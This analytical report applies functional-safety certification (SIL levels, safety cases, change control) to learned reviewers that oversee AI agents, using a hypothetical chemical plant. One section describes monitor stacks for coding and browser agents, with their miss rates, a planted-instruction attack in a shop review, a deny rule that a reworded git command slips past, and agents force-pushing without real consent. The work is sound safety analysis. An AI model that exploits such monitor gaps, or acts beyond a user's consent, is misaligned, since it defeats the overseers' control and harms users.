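The failure probability is also only one of several requirements. ABB's *SIL Methodology* explains that a safety function must also satisfy architectural constraints, such as those on redundancy, and have sufficient systematic capability. Systematic capability is a grade for how well the development process guards against systematic failures. Without a specification, the reviewer's developers could not earn that grade in the usual way.

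Ladkin and Littlewood report that assessors often meet developers who want to "put in the numbers" from an operating record and receive a SIL. They say this generally fails because the record does not meet the conditions the statistics require. In one case they describe, an operating system had 100 million failure-free hours, apparently enough for SIL 3. But each run from start-up to shutdown was a single, practically unrepeatable sequence of inputs, so future use could not have the same distribution as the record.

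IEC 61508 gives mixed guidance on probabilistic testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4, while Part 7 states that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult. The standard sets failure targets for safety functions but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of those targets. Ladkin and Littlewood think such a demonstration should be routine, but they know of very few cases in which a developer has provided one. An assessor who asks the plant for a measured miss rate would therefore be asking for a kind of evidence that most certified safety software has never had.

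## Oversight stacks for AI agents in use and in research

In software development, companies have published miss rates for learned reviewers. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. These agents used to stop and ask the programmer before most risky steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, which suggests that many approved them without reading. Both companies now offer a second language model that answers the requests in the programmer's place.

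### One command through two coding tools

Suppose a programmer tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes that colleagues will review). The agent proposes a force-push, which overwrites the shared copy of the work and can erase what a colleague has added.

In Anthropic's Claude Code, the command goes through a fixed order of checks, and the first one that applies decides. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user documentation, gives the order for auto mode:

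1. **Hand-written rules.** A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule stops for the programmer, and an allow rule lets it run.
2. **Built-in exemptions.** With a few exceptions, the agent can read files, and edit those in its working folder, without review.
3. **The learned reviewer.** It judges nearly everything else. It receives the programmer's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions, but neither the agent's explanations nor the contents of files and web pages.

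If no rule mentions pushes, the force-push reaches the reviewer, which has its own ranked instructions in ordinary prose. Hard prohibitions always apply, but an exception or an explicit request can lift softer ones, such as the one against force-pushing. "Force-push this branch" would lift it, but "clean up the PR" should not.

The hard prohibitions resemble fixed rules, but a language model applies them, so they are only as reliable as the model's interpretation. For anything that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which takes effect before the reviewer and which nothing can override. However, deny rules match a command as written, so a rule for commands that begin with "git push" misses "git -C folder push", which can do the same thing.

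OpenAI's Codex starts with a sandbox, which confines the agent to certain folders and by default cuts off the network. A force-push needs the network, so the agent has to ask to leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent then judges the request. This reviewer receives the conversation, including the first agent's visible messages, and relevant commands with their output. It can also look up missing facts. If it refuses, the first agent must find a safer way or ask the programmer. The programmer can approve one retry, but the reviewer judges the retry too and may still refuse it. The reviewer does not judge actions the first agent takes inside the sandbox.

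Both reviewers can approve an action that would otherwise wait for a person, so Claude Code denies the action if its reviewer returns no verdict. Both tools also limit an agent's retries. After three refusals in a row, Claude Code returns to manual approval and Codex ends the current turn.

### A purchase in Chrome

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) recommends combining deterministic controls with defences that use a model's reasoning. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a stack that combines the two for an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf.

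Suppose a user asks for a blue T-shirt, and a customer review on the shop's page contains planted text telling the agent to send the user's address to another site. While the planning model reads the page, a learned classifier looks for planted instructions and can stop the agent from acting on them. If the planner still proposes visiting the other site, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic judges whether the step serves the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the page, so the planted text cannot reach it directly. A variant of the critic decides whether the new site is relevant to the task. A fixed check also limits the URLs the model writes to known, public ones, because a URL can itself contain private data.

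Any of these layers can stop the visit, and Parker describes no way for one layer to overrule another's refusal. Before a purchase, the agent tries to pause so that the user can approve or complete the payment. Sites on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, trigger a similar request. Parker gives no error rates. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, still described the critic as part of Chrome's agent in August 2026.

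The stacks differ in what their reviewers can read, which would matter a great deal in the batch plant. The only sign there of the crew on the transfer line is a sentence in the shift log, which an agent would read as a file. Anthropic and Google keep untrusted text away from their reviewers so that nobody can use it to mislead them. Auto mode's reviewer would therefore not receive that sentence by default, and neither would Chrome's critic. Codex's reviewer could receive it, along with anything a malicious person had written in the log. Claude Code lets its operator attach notes to a result for the reviewer, so the plant could use these to pass on selected log entries.

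### How often the reviewers are wrong

The figures for auto mode come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and the company's August report. The Codex figures come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

| Reviewer and date | Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% |
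| Auto mode, March 2026 | Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Commands inserted into paid testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after fixes | Not given | 7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | Not given | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic planted instructions, three kinds of attack | Not given | 0.7% |
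| Auto-review, April 2026 | Runs from MonitoringBench (Hard), where one refusal counts as a catch | Not given | 3.9% |

False alarms were rare. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions by Anthropic's staff, and Auto-review refused 0.9% of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved.

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real cases. With about nine misses in 52 cases, the true rate could be as high as 28% (at 95% confidence). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. In one example, the agent force-pushed after the user asked it to "clean up the PR".

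Anthropic also accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. Auto mode's reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If the check flags the action, the same model reads the same input again and reasons in writing. Claude Code blocks the action only if both stages flag it, as two computers must agree before a stick pusher acts. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases but flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A programmer might find that many interruptions intolerable. A plant with 200 harmless actions a day would get 17 false alarms instead of one, but its operators might well prefer the quick check because it misses less.

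The August test also measured how often people refuse dangerous commands. A research vendor replaced the text of one permission request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, so a plant operator may do better.

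The counts also show that a tired person adds little to auto mode's reviewer. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). If commands had needed approval from both a tester and the reviewer, the miss rate would have been 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the reviewer alone.

### The comparison with SIL 1

Auto mode's miss rates of 17% and 11% are outside the SIL 1 band (a probability of failure on demand of 0.01 to 0.1). Auto-review's miss rate of 9.7% is just inside that band, and its other rate, 0.7%, would be in the SIL 2 band. The higher figures are close to 0.1, the lowest probability of failure that analysts may assume for an ordinary control system with no safety certificate.

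The comparison gives a rough sense of scale but can't be used to assign a level, partly because the result depends heavily on the test. Auto-review's miss rate on planted instructions rises from 0.7% to 9.8% when OpenAI includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. They may be right, but an assessor would want to decide what counts as dangerous before seeing the results.

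The pfd column also applies only to functions that face less than one demand a year. Suppose a company's agents propose one dangerous action a week, and the reviewer misses one in ten. It then fails about

0.1 / 168 hours = 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour,

which is 60 times the weak end of SIL 1 for frequent demands. To reach SIL 1, the reviewer could miss no more than about one dangerous action in 600.

These figures also leave out dangerous actions that never reach the reviewer. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the user's permission. Among the actions that reached the reviewer, the miss rate was 70%. This account is second-hand and deserves limited weight, but the gap illustrates why a safety integrity level applies to a whole function, because fixed exemptions let some actions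 skip the reviewer and add to the misses.

Tests of a whole stack can mislead in the other direction. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attacks with planted instructions, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. By that measure, about three in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded without Auto-review still succeeded with it. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

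Neither company claims a safety integrity level. Anthropic says auto mode is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees.

### A panel that votes

A company could use several reviewers instead of one. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, built a prototype in which two to seven language models vote on each change that an agent proposes to cloud infrastructure. The agent submits the change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a record of what it observed. The software then scores the possible harm from 0 to 1:

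base = max(blast radius × privilege, γ × irreversibility, λ × data sensitivity)

score = 1 − (1 − base) × (1 − η × uncertainty)

The company chooses γ, λ and η, each between 0 and 1. For example, deleting a small backup might score 0.1 for blast radius, 0.5 for privilege and 1 for irreversibility. With γ = 0.9 and no sensitive data, the base score is 0.9, because the formula takes the worst factor instead of averaging them. If the evidence is thin, with an uncertainty of 0.5 and η = 0.4, the score rises to 0.92. A higher score means a larger panel, a higher threshold for approval and less tolerance for reviewers whose errors coincide.

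Each reviewer has a role, such as security auditor or backup specialist, and a weight based on its past reliability. A change passes if the weighted approvals reach the threshold and no reviewer in a critical role rejects it with high confidence. He and Yu tested the panel on 120 unsafe and 250 safe scenarios, with five runs of each:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
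| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model that checks its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel of copies did no better than the single model, so the gain came from using different models and roles. When He and Yu gave all the reviewers generic roles, the rate of unsafe approvals rose to 14.8%. In a simulation where the reviewers' errors coincided completely, the rate was 8.4%.

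The 0.3% looks like SIL 2 performance, but the test is too small to support that. Repeating a scenario five times does not create five independent cases, and even a perfect score on 120 scenarios would support only a claim that the rate is below about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. He and Yu also generated the scenarios from a limited set of templates and took the examples for tuning the panel from the same collection. The 34.7% approval rate reported for fixed rules is hard to explain, because fixed rules should give the same verdict in all five runs and so approve a whole number of the 120 unsafe scenarios. Approving 41 would be 34.2%, and approving 42 would be 35.0%.

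He and Yu prove a different property, which they call gate integrity. If the execution gate works and its keys stay secret, no change can take effect without valid signed votes from exactly the panel that the selection procedure chose. The proof shows that the vote happened and that nobody tampered with it, but not that the reviewers were right. The "collective certification" in the paper's subtitle means the panel's approval of a single change. He and Yu do not claim functional safety certification, and they did not test safety-critical physical systems.

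### Three layers with separate guarantees

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. The first layer checks the plan against the user's intentions and the rules before the agent observes anything. The second uses sensor data to decide whether the agent may act under current conditions. The third monitors the movement itself. In their example, a care robot must visit three rooms. The plan is acceptable, but one room turns out to be closed for a clinical procedure, so the second layer blocks that visit.

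Each layer has a contract: if its assumption holds, it guarantees some property with a stated probability. The guarantee of one layer serves as the assumption of the next. By the chain rule of probability,

P(all three hold) = P(plan) × P(conditions, given plan) × P(movement, given both).

Multiplying in this way is valid even if the layers do not fail independently, because each factor is conditional on the ones before it. If engineers know only the three separate probabilities, the result is still at least their sum minus 2. This minimum is 0.97 if each probability is 0.99, but only 0.7 if each is 0.9.

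This arithmetic is sound, but someone still has to measure the probabilities, and Bensalem and colleagues say that estimating them from runs that are not independent is an open problem. Their claim that three layers are the minimum is partly a matter of definition, because they would say that a single program doing all three jobs contained the three stages. They call for independently certified layers, but they present the architecture as a sketch and do not claim that anyone has certified it.

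In the batch plant, the middle layer has to determine whether the transfer line is clear of crew. Bensalem and colleagues want that layer to give a deterministic yes or no. But the answer depends on an estimate of the state of the world, and here a language model would have to produce that estimate from the shift log.

### Hard gates for industrial advice

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) covers the setting closest to the batch plant. It tests the advice that language models give during faults in a chemical reactor or a distillation column. It evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because a model can correctly identify a loss of cooling and still recommend a dangerous action.

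The model's proposal must pass five gates: the record is complete, the evidence is valid, the proposal reflects an understanding of the hazard, the model's authority and the plant's procedures permit the action, and a simulation predicts acceptable consequences. A proposal that fails any gate gets no score, so doing well on the other gates cannot compensate. If the model correctly diagnoses the cooling fault but relies on a flow meter known to be unreliable, its proposal fails the evidence gate, though a recommendation to check the meter could pass. In one of the distillation cases, the model lacks the authority to act and should escalate to a person.

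Anyone can replay the checks on the same proposal with the same version of the benchmark and get the same verdict. The plant data and safety rules behind that verdict could still be wrong, since people wrote them. Misra and colleagues state that no result is a functional safety certification or permission to deploy an autonomous controller.

ADMITBench tests the component that gives advice, not a reviewer. But the batch plant's engineers could use the same approach to build a test set for their reviewer, since each proposal that fails a gate is an example of what the reviewer should block. They would have to add cases where the only evidence of danger is a remark in a shift log.

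### What a certificate for an agent would attest

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, write that companies' AI agents in regulated industries do not yet have a counterpart to DO-178C. Of the standards and laws they review, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, a US standards initiative from February 2026 covers agents' identity, security and interoperability, and the EU AI Act requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems. They criticise such frameworks for specifying what to verify but not how.

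A proposed "Trust Certificate" for a particular version of an agent would state which actions the agent may take, in which subject areas, under which rules and with how much autonomy. Software generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry's regulations, and the verdict is approved, conditional or rejected. In a pilot covering finance, insurance and healthcare, this method's scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented customers. Its advantage over simply asking a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An approval based on these scenarios would leave more than half of the requirements untested.

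Such testing can still find faults. During a trial run at a Vietnamese bank, an agent that checked customers against a sanctions list missed two matches because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. This failure was systematic in the traditional sense and could be corrected.

The proposed Trust Certificate differs from functional safety mainly in its starting point. IEC 61508 starts with a hazard and sets a target for the function that protects against it. The certificate starts with the agent's permitted behaviour and sets no target failure rates for individual hazards. Its requirements become stricter as the agent gains autonomy, whereas safety integrity levels depend on the risk reduction needed. An agent that orders stationery without supervision would therefore need more testing than one that only advises operators on when to open the transfer line.

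## Safety cases and model updates

The rail table that grades machine learning as "not recommended" belongs to a regime that prescribes techniques. The alternative is to ask for a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can be about a trained model as easily as hand-written code, so people who want learned components in safety systems tend to favour safety cases.

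IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, explains why prescribed techniques are poorly suited to AI. Safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system operates deterministically and is safe in every function. AI developers cannot prove this with conventional techniques, so they need "alternative safety arguments". British enforcing authorities already accommodate such arguments by letting applicants argue from first principles where no standard or recognised code of practice exists.

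### One claim about the reviewer

Suppose the batch plant wants to claim something modest for its learned reviewer.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the shift log mentions people working on line 7 and the agent proposes a transfer through it, the reviewer fails to stop the transfer at most one time in ten |
| Argument | A reviewer with a higher miss rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time, the test logs resemble real ones, and the plant runs the version it tested |
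| Evidence | 46 test logs with one miss, records of who chose and labelled the logs, and the model version stored with each verdict |
| Assumptions | Next year's log entries and proposals will resemble last year's, and the vendor reports the version correctly |

An assessor can challenge each part separately. If one supervisor wrote all 46 logs, for example, the statistics would still be correct, but the logs wouldn't show how the reviewer performs on anyone else's wording. The engineers would have to collect more logs or narrow the claim to that supervisor's shifts.

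The claim doesn't cover jobs that nobody wrote down. To support the broader claim that the reviewer protects the crew, the plant would also have to assume that supervisors record every job, which is false in most plants. A full safety case is a tree of such claims, and many of its weaknesses are in the steps between them.

The plant also knows little about how the vendor trained the model. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes modular cases, in which a manufacturer builds its argument on its suppliers' cases. This approach would suit a purchased reviewer, but the vendor of a general-purpose model has little reason to write a safety case that a chemical plant can use.

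### Four routes

| Route | What the developer produces | Official standing |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50129 | A safety case for a railway signalling system | European standard; signalling suppliers already write such cases |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for an autonomous vehicle | American National Standard since April 2020; voluntary |
| AMLAS | An argument for one learned component | Guidance from the University of York; no legal force |
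| Overarching Properties | An argument that an avionics product has three general properties | Proposal; a regulator would have to accept it for each project |

Railways already use EN 50129, which makes it look like the easiest route. Its safety case contains the system's definition, reports on quality and safety management, a technical safety report and references to related cases. The supplier must also show that the software meets EN 50716, and the "not recommended" grade in that standard still applies. The supplier can include the written justification for machine learning in the safety case, but the assessor can still reject it.

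UL 4600 depends much less on technique. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the standard concentrates on the quality of the argument and is not a test. Road regulators moved the same way in 2026. California finalised rules in April that tighten the safety-case and reporting duties of all makers of autonomous vehicles, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The law blog Inside Global Tech reports that the state will evaluate the substance of each case and may bring in outside experts. The state rejected commenters' objection that this went further than UL 4600's definition of a safety case.

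In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted global rules for driverless vehicles. Session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the drafts as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. The vehicles must still drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules do not apply to chemical plants, but they are the best evidence that major regulators will accept a safety argument for a product that depends heavily on learned components.

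AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), developed at the University of York, is the most specific of the four. Its six stages cover the component's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developer produces evidence and the part of the safety argument it supports. AMLAS is designed mainly for supervised learning that ends before deployment, so it suits a small classifier trained on the plant's own logs better than a rented language model.

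The Overarching Properties came out of work by the FAA, NASA and industry on a more general alternative to standards like DO-178C. The developer would have to show three things:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is what people actually want from the product.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the definition requires under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

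The runway camera's developers might meet all three if the definition is a performance target. Innocuity would be the hardest to show for a language model. The plant needs the model to read shift logs, but the same weights also let it write poems and follow instructions planted in a log. Nobody can separate the parts the plant needs from the rest and show that the rest is harmless.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

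Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at MIT, objected in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. The standard example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the key dangers.

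The usual reply is to make the argument stricter. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) advocate deductive steps, in which the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are true. "The reviewer passed 46 tests, so it rarely misses" becomes deductive only when the engineers add that the tests are representative, a claim that also needs evidence. The method also requires developers to record and answer possible objections, called defeaters.

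A list of techniques also has this problem. When Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C, they found that many of its steps had no stated justification. An applicant who follows the list is not prompted to question those steps.

I expect strict logic in a safety case to help less than independent assessment, because a biased team can build a valid argument on a convenient test set. This is particularly easy with learned components, since whoever chooses the test cases largely determines the measured miss rate. The plant could let the assessor choose the test logs and withhold them from the engineers until the monitor's version is final.

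### Trust in the architecture or in the model

A safety case must rest on either the reviewer itself or the system around it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call these "safe AI" and "safe use of AI" and strongly prefer the second. They argue that engineers should treat a model as an untrusted black box, check it from outside, and arrange several layers of defence so that no single failure causes an accident.

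Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing is not enough. An assessor also needs to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has its critical properties, and nobody knows this for a large model. Developers train language models to suppress harmful outputs, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to stay imperfect because the defects are individually rare and very numerous. They regard aligning opaque models as intractable and want policymakers to require external monitoring, diversity and fail-safe mechanisms instead.

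This is clearly right for the runaway reaction, because the thermometer and the heating cut-off protect the plant whatever the agent proposes. Studying the agent's training would add almost nothing.

The argument for transferring assurance from the model to a checker is harder to sustain, as Bloomfield and Rushby partly concede. They think that where AI provides a system's main function, checking it will probably take more AI. They call for research on external checkers, including ones built with AI, that differ from the systems they watch and are demonstrably more reliable. If the checker uses AI, demonstrating its reliability again requires assuring a model, though one with a narrower job.

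"More reliable" also needs to be defined by how often the reviewer catches the agent's mistakes. Overall accuracy can be misleading, because if one proposal in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time but catches none of the dangerous ones.

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) accepts that safety is largely a property of whole systems, but there is still a case for assuring the model itself. Engineers can measure properties of a component that bear on safety, such as its accuracy, and state how uncertain the measurement is. If only one layer can detect the danger, they need to do this however the layers are arranged. The plant can avoid relying on the model by putting a lock on the valve, but where that isn't possible, its safety case needs a claim like the one about line 7.

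### Learned and learning AI

A safety case applies to only one version of a model. The FAA's roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing while in service. For learned AI, the applicant does the safety assurance once, during design. The applicant may train an update on data recorded in service, but each new version goes through safety assurance again. Repeating that work limits how often a manufacturer can release updates.

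AI that keeps learning in operation may change after every flight, so nobody can qualify each version. The assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests that it may need new regulations, with active monitoring or recurrent certification.

A hosted language model is a learned system in these terms, since its weights do not change while it reads a log. To the plant, though, it can behave like a learning system if the vendor replaces it without notice. The plant also has to watch for drift with frozen weights, which will occur if it stores the reviewer's past verdicts and feeds them back as examples.

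### What a change normally sets off

Under IEC 61508, a modification that could affect safety starts with an impact analysis. Engineers work out which functions and hazards the change could affect, return to the earliest affected stage of development, and repeat the work from there. Aviation has a similar analysis, and regulators are more involved in changes that appreciably affect airworthiness than in minor ones.

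For conventional software, the analysis usually saves work. Correcting 180 degrees to 108 affects one shutdown routine and whatever uses its result, so testers can focus on those and rerun only some of the other tests. A new version of a language model may change every weight, so engineers can't show that any part of its behaviour is unaffected and have to test the whole reviewer again. They can still keep their evidence for the gate, the valves and the shutdown system if those are properly separate.

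None of this works unless the plant knows when a model has changed. For cloud-based development tools, CENELEC's draft amendment advises recording the versions of models, data sets and external services, with the vendor's help or through the developer's own tracking. That advice does not cover functions in service, but the plant could adopt it and add a fixed rule that the gate treats any verdict from a model version not on the approved list as a block. In Yang's experience, an older model answered many requests meant for Claude Opus 5, which suggests that the rule would be triggered in practice.

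### A retired model and a replaced agent

When the vendor retires the reviewer's model, the 46 test logs become evidence about a program that no longer runs. If the plant claims no risk reduction from the reviewer, it can switch the reviewer off and carry on, provided the operators haven't come to depend on it. If transfers need the reviewer's approval, a person has to approve them until a replacement passes. The vendor's notice period may well be shorter than the time an assessor needs, so the plant should have the manual procedure ready from the start.

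Replacing the agent is easier to overlook, because the reviewer's version number stays the same. The reviewer's miss rate depends on what the agent proposes. Suppose it misses 5% of obvious dangers and 40% of subtle ones, and the new agent makes fewer mistakes but mostly subtle ones:

| | Obvious dangers a year | Subtle dangers a year | Expected misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 40 | 10 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 12% |
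| New agent | 5 | 15 | 0.25 + 6 = 6.25 | 31% |

The reviewer's probability of failure on demand (its miss rate) has more than doubled, yet about the same number of dangerous actions get through. An assessor would greatly overestimate the danger by looking only at the miss rate, and underestimate it by looking only at the better agent. The safety case has to include both the miss rate and the number of demands, and a new agent invalidates both figures.

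Replacing the agent can also invalidate the argument that the agent and its reviewer are independent. If the plant chose them from different vendors and then buys its next agent from the reviewer's vendor, the new agent and the reviewer may make the same mistakes.

### Three ways to handle updates

| Method | What the plant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Keeps the version it tested | The plant changes around the model, and the vendor may withdraw it |
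| Regression testing | Reruns the old tests on each new version | The tests cover only problems that somebody thought of earlier |
| Pre-agreed change plan | Settles with the assessor in advance which changes are allowed and what tests they must pass | The assessor has to foresee which tests will matter |

Freezing the model is the simplest approach to defend, and it works best when the plant can store the weights and run the model on its own computers. A frozen model keeps any weakness to planted instructions that people discover later, and its operating conditions still change after testing as new supervisors and recipes arrive.

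Regression tests take little effort, but the total number of misses doesn't show which cases are newly missed. Suppose the old version missed 50 of 1,000 test cases and the new one misses 40. Perhaps 25 of those 40 are cases that the old version caught, including some that the operators had stopped checking. The engineers should compare the two versions case by case.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a poor reviewer will pass by chance. A reviewer that misses one danger in ten has about a 5% chance of passing the 46-log test. If the plant tries ten versions this poor and their results are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one will pass. To keep that chance near 5% over ten attempts, the plant would have to test each version on just over 70 logs and allow at most one miss. The logs should be new each time, or the engineers will gradually tune the reviewer to the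 test.

Medical device regulation has the clearest model for a change plan. Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer include planned changes in its application. If the Food and Drug Administration approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The plant's version might allow a new model from the same vendor, with the same instructions and the same authority, once it passes a test on fresh logs that the assessor chose. The plan would fix the number of attempts at the test, and transfers would return to manual approval whenever no version has passed. A new agent, a new kind of hazard or any extra authority for the reviewer would fall outside the plan and go back to the assessor.

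## A mixed stack taken through certification

Before an assessor can agree to a change plan, the plant needs a first version of the stack that passes. A sceptical engineer might say that no version with a learned reviewer in it ever could, and give a three-line argument:

1. Certification requires determinism.
2. Learned reviewers are not deterministic.
3. So nobody can certify a learned reviewer.

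The conclusion follows only if "determinism" means the same thing in both premises.

| Sense | Does certification require it? | Does the reviewer lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Rarely: the FAA asked it of tools that produce flight code | As usually run, yes, but the plant can pay for it |
| Bounded timing | Yes, where a late answer is dangerous | No, with reserved hardware and a timeout |
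| Correct variation | Of other tools, under DO-178B | Yes: some of its possible verdicts are wrong |
| Prior specification | Yes, in more detail as the level rises | Yes |
| Definite cause | No: IEC 61508 uses the word to describe failures | Only if random numbers and server load don't count as causes |

People who defend the second premise usually mean repeatability. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and their partners note that engineers usually build randomness into language models. That is true, but the argument then works only if the first premise is also about repeatability, which the standards rarely demand. ISO/IEC come close to demanding it when they describe the behaviour of a well-tested safety function as "ideally deterministic and repeatable". But they are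 warning about models that keep learning in service, and a frozen reviewer can meet the ideal. They also note that people often call an AI system's output unpredictable although the algorithm itself is deterministic.

So the argument equivocates between repeatability, which its evidence is about, and prior specification, which makes it persuasive. It would be a different and much better argument if both premises were about prior specification.

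### The better argument

1. High integrity requires behaviour that people have specified and verified in advance.
2. A plant uses a learned reviewer exactly where nobody can write the specification.
3. So a learned reviewer cannot have high integrity where the plant needs it.

This version doesn't depend on sampling, temperature or server load. It also leaves the engineers with nothing to verify the reviewer against, because anything they could specify would go into the gate as a fixed rule.

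The best objection to the first premise is that safety systems already include people. Nobody has a specification of an operator's brain, yet the draft scope of IEC 61508 that BSI reproduces says a person can form part of a safety-related system. According to guidance on control systems from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, designers typically assume that an operator fails to act correctly on one demand in ten, and with exceptional care they may be able to claim one in a hundred.

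These numbers also limit the objection, because a factor of 100 falls far short of SIL 3 or 4. Nobody specifies the operator, but HSE's guidance on safety-related alarms calls for a written response that is simple, obvious and invariant, so the task is specified. The first premise therefore holds for the upper levels but not for the lowest ones, and a reviewer would need an equally narrow task to receive the same credit as an operator.

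CENELEC support the second premise almost explicitly, saying that machine learning is of value where truth tables and Boolean logic cannot fully express the requirements. EASA similarly note that it is difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour by breaking requirements down step by step. The objection is that the plant does have a specification. "Never open a line while people are working on it" is complete and unambiguous, and a supervisor who was there can say whether any given verdict was right.

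But that requirement is about the plant. The reviewer takes text as input, so testers can only sample the possible inputs. The objection therefore supports only a measured miss rate for the reviewer, with all the limits of testing.

The better argument rules out a high-integrity claim for the reviewer today, but it still allows a small claim, or using the reviewer with no claim at all. Its second premise describes the plant as it is now, which the engineers can change.

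### How an assessor divides up the risk

Process plants often use layer of protection analysis, which works like Lundteigen's calculation for the tank but treats each cause of a hazardous event separately. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a draft annex to IEC 61511 that explains it.

The annex's example is a batch reactor that loses its cooling water once in ten years. The team gives credit for a low chance of ignition (0.1), the control system that shuts off the steam (0.1), an operator who responds to an alarm (0.1), restricted access (0.1) and a relief valve (0.01). That leaves

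0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per year.

If the cause is instead a fault in the steam control loop, the team can't count that loop as protection, and the result is ten times higher.

To count as an independent layer, a protection must reduce the risk at least tenfold and pass four tests. It must be designed for one particular hazardous event, be independent of the other layers, deal with both random and systematic failures, and allow regular checks. The plant's reviewer does well on the fourth test because engineers can rerun stored logs at any time. It fails the first if it judges every kind of action. Restricting it to checking for people on line 7 would fix that, but it would still have problems with independence and systematic failures.

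### The temperature limit

The frequencies in both of the plant's assessments are invented. For the runaway reaction, suppose the company accepts one with someone nearby at most once in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁴ per year. The agent requests a dangerously high setpoint once a year. The heating control sticks on once in ten years, whatever the setpoint. Someone is near the reactor a tenth of the time.

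| Cause | Per year | Gate | Someone nearby | Shutdown system | Result per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks for too high a setpoint | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Heating control sticks on | 0.1 | No help | 0.1 | 0.004 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | | | | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |

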